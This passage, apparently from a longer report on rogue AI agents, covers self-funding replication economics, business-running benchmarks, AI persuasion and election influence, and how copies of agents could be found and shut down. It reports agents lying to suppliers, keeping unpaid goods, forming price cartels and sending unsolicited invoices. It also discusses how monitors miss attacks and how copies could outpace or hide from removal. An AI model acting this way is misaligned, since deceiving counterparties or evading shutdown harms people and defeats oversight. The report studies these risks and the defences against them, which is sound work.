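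Every task in these incidents had an end point, even when the agents could not reach it. An agent told to earn money never finishes, so a trained habit of getting past every obstacle could keep it going as long as a goal of its own would. An agent driven by that habit might still obey a clear order to stop, if someone could get the order to every copy.

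## Can an agent earn enough to keep itself running?

An agent that earns its own income doesn't have to steal computing power or rely on an operator who may lose interest. It can rent machines like other customers, which makes it harder to distinguish from them, and it can spend any surplus on running copies of itself.

### The break-even accounting

Suppose a copy earns *r* dollars a day and spends *c* dollars a day on its model, server and other needs. It can keep running as long as *r* is at least *c*. If a new copy costs *s* dollars to set up, the surplus pays for one after *s*/(*r* − *c*) days.

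To use invented numbers, a copy that earns $12 a day and spends $10 would take 20 days to save the $40 it needs to start another copy. If every copy does the same and nobody shuts any down, the population doubles every 20 days. If somebody shuts a copy down before it has saved the $40, it starts no others.

Small changes in earnings or costs have a large effect on the wait, because the surplus is a small difference between two larger numbers. If earnings fall from $12 to $11, the wait doubles to 40 days, and at $10 copying stops. If earnings stay at $12 and costs fall from $10 to $8, the wait halves. An agent running on hijacked household devices would pay almost nothing for computing, so this limit would hardly apply to it.

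Copies also compete with each other, since they have the same skills and look for the same work. Suppose customers spend a total of $12,000 a day on the work these agents can do. A thousand copies earn $12 each a day. With 1,100 copies, each earns $10.91 and needs 44 days to pay for a successor. With 1,200, each earns $10, which only covers its costs, so the population stops growing.

The thought experiment *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a price war. One descendant learns to use fewer tokens, bids below the market rate and wins far more jobs. Another tries harder jobs, fails at them and runs out of money. Lower prices might bring in new customers, but much of the low bidder's gain would be work that other agents would otherwise have won. A population would have to find new kinds of work or cheaper computing to keep growing.

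### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes but brought them back within days.

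For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, used newer models and gave them better tools. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, added as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

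Staff could still talk the agents into illegal deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The profitable weeks are only weak evidence that an agent could support itself. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of bad deals. The customers were colleagues in the same building, so Claudius never had to look for any.

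Simulations leave out the physical work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Progress has been fast, as the earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35. But a good strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year.

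GPT-6 Sol used only $104 of computing over the simulated year, which leaves a profit of about $13,800. If that were real money, it would pay for another $500 starting balance every 13 days.

Competition lowered income in the same tests. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, they finished with 27, 25 and 12 percent less money, respectively, than when each ran alone. A population of copies would include many more than three sellers.

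#### Misconduct for profit

Several models cheated without being told to. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, all three of the new models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

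The older Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the most money. On this evidence, selecting agents for income would not necessarily favour dishonest ones, though telling an agent to make money is not enough to keep it honest.

### Businesses that have to find customers

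Models can do even better in other simulations. Princeton University's CEO-Bench gives a model $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a start-up. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), most models went bankrupt, but Claude Fable 5 finished its better run with $47 million and used less than $400 of computing.

Results with real money have been much worse. In July 2026 the company Bottleneck Labs gave an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol a bank account, a computer and a working phone app to promote. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that after 24 hours the app had gone from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue and a loss of $447.

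The company then gave agents running on seven leading models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Together, the agents spent $360 in the outside world and about $2,800 on computing, which is roughly $130 of computing per agent per day. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

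An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they had not ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, sent so many unwanted offers to job seekers that one complained in a public forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices, so it is not known whether any of the recipients would have paid.

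In December, Andon Labs published a more orderly test. Three of the strongest public models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), and each had a bank account, a card and a website. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all fifteen businesses, from $18 to $503.

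| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business, before computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers who wanted to pay. Fable was the only one that had steady sales, mostly of printed funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but it spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in.

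All twelve sales came through online advertising, but Fable turned only 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, compared with the roughly 4 percent that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people. At the human rate, and with orders of the same size, the same clicks would have brought in about $328 per business against $343 of spending. Fable would have nearly broken even before paying for its own computing.

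Few new businesses run by people make a profit in three days either. They pay for advertising and set-up first, and customers return later, if at all. The agents could therefore do better in a longer test, but they could also do worse, since Faisal notes that the timing of this one favoured holiday products.

An agent could sell its labour instead of searching for customers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including those two, attempted real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. That standard is demanding, and an agent that costs a few dollars a day to run could survive on much simpler jobs if clients would hire it and other agents did not bid the price down.

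Legal businesses are also weak evidence of what an agent could earn from crime. When Anthropic published the first phase of Project Vend, it warned that criminals or other hostile groups might use such business skills to finance their activities, but it didn't estimate how much they could earn. A criminal agent would not be bound by the rules of these tests, but police and banks would try to stop it.

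### Projects that tell agents to pay their own way

Some developers have already released agents that are supposed to support themselves. The most ambitious is Automaton, an open-source project by Sigil Wen. Each agent is designed to pay for its own computing, improve itself, make copies of itself and stop existing when it runs out of money. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed in February 2026 that thousands of these agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue.

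Spent credit is a cost, so the claim, even if true, is not evidence that the agents earn anything. Wen's company also supplies servers for such agents and benefits from interest in them. Wen presents the project as a contribution to safety, arguing that it is better to build autonomous AI in the open than in secret.

The platform iLands gives its agents a token budget that shrinks with everything they do. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that these agents sent to the news site Futurism in six weeks. The agents offered articles and odd services, or pleaded for money. One agent, whose profile picture looked like a child, had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and wrote that its listing had "zero orders in 26 days".

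The agent called the search for work a "survival mechanic", but this need not reflect a wish to survive. The company designed the budget and can refill it. The emails may still preview how self-funding agents would behave, because an appeal to sympathy costs almost nothing to send.

In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI agent has $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000 honestly, and publishes its own accounts. At the end of the second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. Its only product was a $39 guide to running an agent in the same way. It had also found another AI that sold similar kits and still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

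People have set agents to trade on prediction markets, take small jobs and issue cryptocurrency tokens. Some report profits, but their claims are hard to judge because several of them sell advice on how to repeat their success. A convincing case would need bank or payment records that an outsider had checked. The accounts would have to include the cost of computing and exclude any money from the operator or from curious supporters.

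### Identity checks, bank accounts and human helpers

None of the agents in the business tests had to get a bank account on its own, because the people running the tests supplied one or handled the payments. The same was true of Luna, the agent running Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. The founders signed the lease themselves, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. It hired employees but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

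An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay. This is a real barrier for an agent that wants to run a shop. It matters less for one that sells small digital services and rents servers, because people in those trades rarely need to go to court over $20.

Identity checks are a bigger obstacle, and the AI Security Institute's tests in early 2025 found that models had trouble with them. In the December businesses, the models' own refusals also got in the way. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth because it would be "a false statement about identity". Neon made up dates of birth twice. Someone who wanted a self-funding agent could choose a model that refuses less, but satisfying a bank that asks for documents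 is much harder than making up a date on a form.

Automaton relies on cryptocurrency because it removes the need for a bank. The agent must still find customers who will pay in cryptocurrency and sellers who will accept it, so payment controls could help contain the agent.

A human helper can solve most of these problems. One person can register a company, open its accounts and let any number of copies trade through them. The helper might be the operator, a hired worker or someone who likes the idea of a free AI. Agents already pay people for help. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines whose agents could ask the company to restock them for a fee.

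Paying a helper could make a copy unprofitable, however. In the illustration above, a helper who took a fifth of the $12 daily income would leave the copy with $9.60 to cover $10 in costs, and it would slowly go broke. A flat fee shared among a thousand copies would add little to each copy's costs. But all thousand would then depend on one person, who could keep the money without fear that the agents would sue, and whose arrest could cut off their income the same day.

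## Could such agents sway an election?

An agent trying to sway an election has to change how people vote, though it doesn't have to make a profit. Worries about this often combine three separate claims: that an AI system can change an individual's mind, that many coordinated agents can distort public debate even if none of them is especially persuasive, and, most far-reaching, that a population of agents with a lasting political goal of its own could change a result. Most of the good evidence is about whether AI can persuade individuals.

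### Persuading one person at a time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares leading AI models with unusually persuasive people. Across four experiments, 6,923 paid participants held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted about something non-political.

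The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

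Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

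*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas people see advertisements whether or not they want to.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject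 came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. On an index of three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

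#### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive an argument. That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

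Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the time of measurement. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on what users chose to talk about. The covert remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

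The two sets of experiments therefore agree more closely than they appear to from their headline figures. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a long conversation on people who had agreed to have one, and Velez and colleagues found that such conversations seldom happen unprompted. Their 21-point figure also comes from a survey taken right after the conversation, and much of that effect would probably fade.

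Persuasion was easier in some ways in the covert experiment than it would be in an election, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and most Americans have weaker opinions about basic income than about candidates. It was harder in other ways, because the hidden instructions were deliberately restrained and the researchers didn't train the model to persuade. Even so, users of the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

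Rogue agents would start with less access to people than the researchers' chatbot had. People came back to that chatbot every week, but a rogue agent would have to approach strangers, who can ignore it. Suppose a candidate is behind by 10,000 votes out of a million, so that just over 5,000 voters would have to switch sides. If one conversation in 50 switched a vote, that would take about 250,000 conversations, or one with every fourth voter. The agents could easily write their side of these conversations, but at 14 minutes each, the median in the British policy experiments, voters would have to spend about 58,000 hours talking to them.

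### Many agents at once

Coordinated agents might influence people without winning any arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and coordinate toward shared goals. By this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little human oversight.

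Their argument starts from the fact that people judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to agree. This is sensible when the others formed their views independently, but a hundred accounts under one operator express only one opinion, and readers may not be able to tell that the accounts are connected. If 100 people in an online discussion are evenly split and 50 agents join one side, a tie looks like a two-to-one majority. Real users may then adopt the apparent majority view and pass it on.

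Schroeder and colleagues also describe harms that don't depend on changing anyone's mind about a candidate. Agents could harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life, or spread doubt about electoral commissions and courts. Once people know that much of what they read online may come from AI, they may stop trusting real people too. These claims are conditional, and much depends on which kinds of posts social media platforms reward.

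The covert chatbot experiment doesn't refute this, because it tested one chatbot talking to one user, without the appearance of a crowd. A more serious difficulty is that political messages have never been scarce, and their senders usually lack an audience. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists produce and translate more material but did not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

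Schroeder and colleagues cite a Russian influence operation on Twitter in 2016 that had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They argue that human operators are slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. That would let an operation try many more approaches, but it would not by itself give people a reason to pay attention. A fixed number of agents also has less effect as the audience grows. If a million people are evenly split, adding a thousand agents to one side raises its share only from 50 to 50.05 percent.

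### What people directing AI have achieved

AI companies can see some influence operations while people are still preparing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including the first four in the table below. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the Iranian operation, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video.

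| Operation | What it produced | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news network run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts | Little observable engagement |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, run by people linked to an Istanbul company | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread into real communities |
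| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily items for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |
| Russian state media aimed at Moldova and other countries | Articles and text for broadcasts | From about 2,000 views for one post to text used on air |
| Iranian operation with seven invented journalists | Almost 100 false news stories | Publication in some legitimate outlets |
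| Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate | One fake video | More than 850,000 views in a day |

These results mostly support the view that having an audience matters more than volume. Thousands of articles on new websites attracted almost nobody, while operations that could use an existing radio station or newspaper reached real people. But Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. The companies also see only operations that use their own models, so they would miss a group running an open-weight model on its own computers.

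View counts can also overstate reach. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that Russian operators used bots to inflate view counts before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The people behind the Malaysian platform asked for a million artificial views for one politician's account. Some of the Texas video's 850,000 views may also have been artificial.

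That video, which appeared the day after early voting began, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, of misconduct. X suspended the account that posted it, but by the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it. Spreading a claim through chatbots is a way around the shortage of attention, because a chatbot already has an audience that trusts it. Still, fairly few people ask chatbots about politics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Other data it describes suggest that people ask chatbots for facts far more often than for advice on how to vote.

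Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the campaigns' own use of AI. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), but Republicans lost heavily.

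However, election results are poor evidence of any one influence's effect. Talarico might have won by more without the video, and the advertisements might have narrowed the Republicans' margin of defeat. The midterms make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect of one or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race.

### Agents with a political goal of their own

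People chose the aims of these operations, paid for them and often did much of the work. None involved a population of agents pursuing its own political goal. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a Russian operation in Latin America recruited local researchers, who apparently didn't know who they were working for and wrote much of its published material.

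US officials' warnings before the midterms were also about governments. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that officials feared foreign states would use AI to plan large campaigns against the elections, although in mid-October it wasn't clear that they were doing so. The known incident closest to an independent campaign is probably the takeover of a German coding wiki by OpenAI's agents, which had nothing to do with politics.

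Some evidence of what models can do comes from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Before releasing two models that spring, the company tested for the first time whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

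That judgement is now more than seven months old, and stronger models have come out since. The test also measured whether models could complete a campaign's tasks, not whether the campaign would change any votes. A model can complete the tasks without changing votes, as the French agency's unread articles showed.

If such agents no longer had an operator, governments would also have nobody to threaten with sanctions or take to court.

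### How a political goal changes containment

A deadline limits how much an agent can gain from copying itself. If a population doubles every 20 days, as in the earlier example of agents that pay for their own copies, it grows only eightfold in the last 60 days before a vote. An operator could match that growth from a single agent by starting eight at the outset. If the population doubles every five days, one agent becomes about 4,000 in the same period, which makes replication much more useful. Before an election, a well-funded operator who starts a thousand agents at once may be a greater danger than one agent that has to multiply.

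Those agents would bring in no income. At $10 a day each, a thousand of them would cost $600,000 over 60 days, about 0.3 percent of what campaigns spent promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. A state or a rich supporter could easily pay this, but investigators could look for the payments and cut them off. Agents without a backer would have to earn, steal or beg for money before they could campaign, so they would face the same obstacles as agents whose only goal is profit.

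The greatest difficulty for defenders is that an agent can do its harm before they remove it. If they take ten days to find and remove it, it may have been active for a third of a 30-day election campaign. The same ten days would be less than 3 percent of a year in which it might have been committing fraud. Stopping a fraud also prevents further losses, and banks can sometimes recover the money. After polling day, voters have already acted on what the agent told them, so removing it doesn't change the result, and courts seldom order a new election.

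Removing the agents can even advance some political goals. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as the manipulation itself. If officials announce a week before the vote that they have found thousands of fake voters online, supporters of the losing side may later cite the announcement as a reason to reject the result. An agent whose goal is to undermine trust in elections would also have no reason to stop on polling day, and might be most active during the count and any legal disputes.

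## How copies could be found and shut down

Outside elections, removing a rogue agent is usually worthwhile even when defenders find it late. Ending an outbreak is harder, because defenders have to remove copies faster than the remaining ones replace them until none are left.

### How fast removal has to be

If nobody removes any copies, a population with doubling time *T* grows at a rate of ln 2/*T* (about 0.69/*T*) a day, or about 17 percent a day when the doubling time is four days. If defenders find and shut down a steady share *m* of the existing copies each day, a population that starts with *N* copies has *N* × e^((ln 2/*T* − *m*) × *t*) copies after *t* days. It shrinks only if *m* is larger than ln 2/*T*. The table gives the result for 1,000 copies after 28 days.

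| Doubling time | No removal | 10% removal rate | 25% removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16 million | 1 million | 15,000 |
| 4 days | 128,000 | 7,800 | 117 |
| 8 days | 11,300 | 690 | 10 |

If the number of copies would double every four days without removals, a removal rate of 10 percent leaves 94 percent fewer than there would have been, but the population still grows nearly eightfold.

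Defenders win if they find half of any batch of copies in less time than the population takes to double. The median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. If defenders took that long, they would lose to any population that doubled in less than ten days. The small replicators in Zhou and Freeman's forecast would probably double faster than that.

A late start also prolongs the shutdown. Suppose copies double every four days, and defenders can remove 25 percent a day but need 20 days to get organised. By then, 1,000 copies have become 32,000. Getting back down to 1,000 takes another 45 days, and reaching the last copy takes about 90 more.

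The formula's most misleading assumption is probably that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 copies hide well, so defenders remove 10 percent of those a day and 25 percent of the rest. The total falls to about 420 after 20 days, and officials might reasonably announce that they are winning. By day 28 the total is back up to 500, and more than three-quarters of those copies are the ones that hide well.

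The formula also ignores reinfection. A cleaned machine that still has the same weakness can be infected again the next day. Both rates will also change, since copies may get better at hiding and defenders at recognising them. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores that growth slows once agents start to run out of suitable computers.

### How long clean-up has taken

Conficker, a well-documented worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In January, a third of machines still lacked the fix. Infected machines checked a changing list of internet addresses every day for new instructions. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the attackers could use them. They mostly succeeded,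 and the attackers eventually abandoned the network of infected machines.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median clean-up rate among the countries studied, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent in a year, or about 0.13 percent a day. Clean-up at that rate would shrink a population only if the population took more than about a year and a half to double.

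Several countries had set up national centres to tell internet providers which customers had infected machines and to help those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on the speed of clean-up, although staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before it opened. Some owners could not remove the worm even with help. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that one internet provider contacted the same customer 36 times. The customer said each time that the machine was clean, but the infection kept coming back.

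A population of AI agents might be easier to clean up than Conficker, because people would have more reason to remove it. Once Conficker had lost its operators, it did little that a computer's owner would notice, and some internet providers may have decided that removing it was not worth the trouble. A language model that fills most of a computer's memory and runs all day is harder to overlook.

Defenders made the Conficker worm mostly harmless by cutting infected machines off from the attackers. That would not work on an agent that runs on its own weights and makes its own plans, because it does not need outside instructions. Defenders would have to remove the agent from the machines it runs on. The Conficker working group counted its failure to clean infected machines as its greatest failure, and SecurityWeek reports that the group said in its own review that a full clean-up might have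 been unrealistic.

Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and other household devices, doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours in August 2016, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. To stop its growth, defenders would have had to find and shut down half of the infected devices every 76 minutes. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues counted nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. The number then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, presumably because Mirai had found most of the devices it could infect.

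At the end of September, Mirai's source code appeared on a public forum. Competing operators produced dozens of variants, some of which could infect new kinds of device. The number of infected devices reached 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. That is a net decline of about 2 percent a day, some 15 times as fast as Conficker's but far too slow to stop anything that doubles within days. Because the code was public, arresting Mirai's author could not end the outbreak, and the same would be true of an agent whose scaffold and weights anyone can download.

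The botnet Kimwolf is more recent and mostly infects cheap Android TV boxes, the kind of device on which Anthropic's researchers ran a language model. By the start of 2026 it had more than two million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that after one attempt to take down its control servers, the botnet went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. The takedown attempt had left the TV boxes as insecure as before.

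In March, police in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf. But CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a new version, built to withstand such seizures, had already been active for a month at the time of the March action. It was still running in August, and researchers could not tell whether the original developers were behind it.

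Defenders in such a campaign may not know whether they are winning. The security firm XLab recorded 2.7 million internet addresses connected to Kimwolf but put the number of infected devices at 1.8 million or more, because home connections change address. Asghari and colleagues warn that in some countries this effect can make a count wrong by a factor of ten within days. An error that large could easily hide the difference between a removal rate of 10 percent and one of 25 percent.

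### Would patching still end an outbreak?

Conficker's fix existed before the worm did, but the outbreak still happened because a patch protects only the machines that receive it. On those machines, one patch could completely block a worm that relied on a single flaw. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that one patch no longer gives complete protection against a worm that looks for a different weakness on each machine, as theirs did in an isolated test network.

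Their worm could also exploit newly published flaws within hours. A company that announces a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers. If a third of machines still lack the fix months later, the announcement may at first help such a worm more than it hurts it.

Patching makes spread harder because every fix removes one way in. The worm used only published flaws and common mistakes, such as reused passwords, so it could not have entered a fully patched and properly set up machine. A more capable model that can find unknown flaws might still get in.

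Defenders can also limit how far a worm spreads after it breaks in. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that each infected machine can reach only a few others. Their test network had no such divisions, which they describe as a worst case, and the worm still needed about five days to reach half of it. Ordinary worms are faster because they do not have to reason about each target. Small devices in the experiment relied on captured machines with GPUs for their reasoning. Defenders could probably disable many other infected devices by shutting down those machines first.

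### Who could act, and what they would miss

A company that hosts a model can cut off every copy that relies on it. OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). When its monitoring system flags a dangerous agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But monitoring can miss agents. In Anthropic's tests, half of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials.

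The provider cannot cut off copies that run on open-weight models. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies use a hosted model and the provider cuts them all off in an hour. If the other 100 double every four days, there will be 1,000 again in less than two weeks. A single shutdown therefore only delays the growth, which is useful if other defenders are ready to act during the delay.

Cloud companies can shut down a copy on a rented machine without knowing which model it runs. They could also verify customers' identities before renting to them. These checks would seriously hinder an agent without a legal identity, but they would not stop a person from renting machines on its behalf. A rule that covered only very large orders would work for monitoring who trains new models, but it would miss an agent that rents a single GPU, which is enough to run a small open-weight model.

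In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed designing AI chips so that they need a valid licence to run. An authority could then disable a chip in the wrong hands by not renewing its licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to use it. It would not affect chips already sold without the feature, or TV boxes.

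Banks and payment companies can limit copying without catching every payment. In the earlier example of a copy that earns $12 a day and spends $10, blocking one payment in six would wipe out the surplus that pays for new copies. Blocking payments mostly slows growth rather than removing copies, but this helps the other defenders: if the doubling time rises from four days to eight, the removal rate they need falls from 17 percent a day to 9. Payment controls would miss agents that run on hijacked devices and would have less effect on those that earn and spend cryptocurrency.

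Device makers and retailers decide whether unprotected TV boxes reach buyers. Krebs on Security found that major online retailers sold boxes with no security, some with malware already installed. It advised owners of the worst models to unplug them, because most people cannot tell whether a device on their home network is infected. Better standards would protect future buyers, but millions of the old boxes will stay in use for years.

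Internet providers are better placed to deal with infected devices, because they can identify the customer behind each one and disconnect it. Companies that operate other parts of the network sometimes have even more influence. Kimwolf spread through a firm that rents out access to household internet connections. In December 2025, the firm closed the gap Kimwolf was using after a student who ran a small security company warned it. That probably protected more households than warning them one at a time would have.

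Police can seize servers, arrest operators and, with a court's permission, sometimes act on the infected devices themselves. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) describes an operation that neutralised a network of hundreds of hijacked routers controlled by Russian military intelligence. Such an operation gets harder with millions of devices in dozens of countries, each with its own courts. Arrests would also achieve less against agents that can continue without their operator.

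None of these groups can see the whole population, so they need to cooperate. Such cooperation already exists against botnets. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the March operation, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), lists some twenty companies and security groups that helped, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, network operators and PayPal. Most of the same organisations would be needed against AI agents.

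### Last resorts

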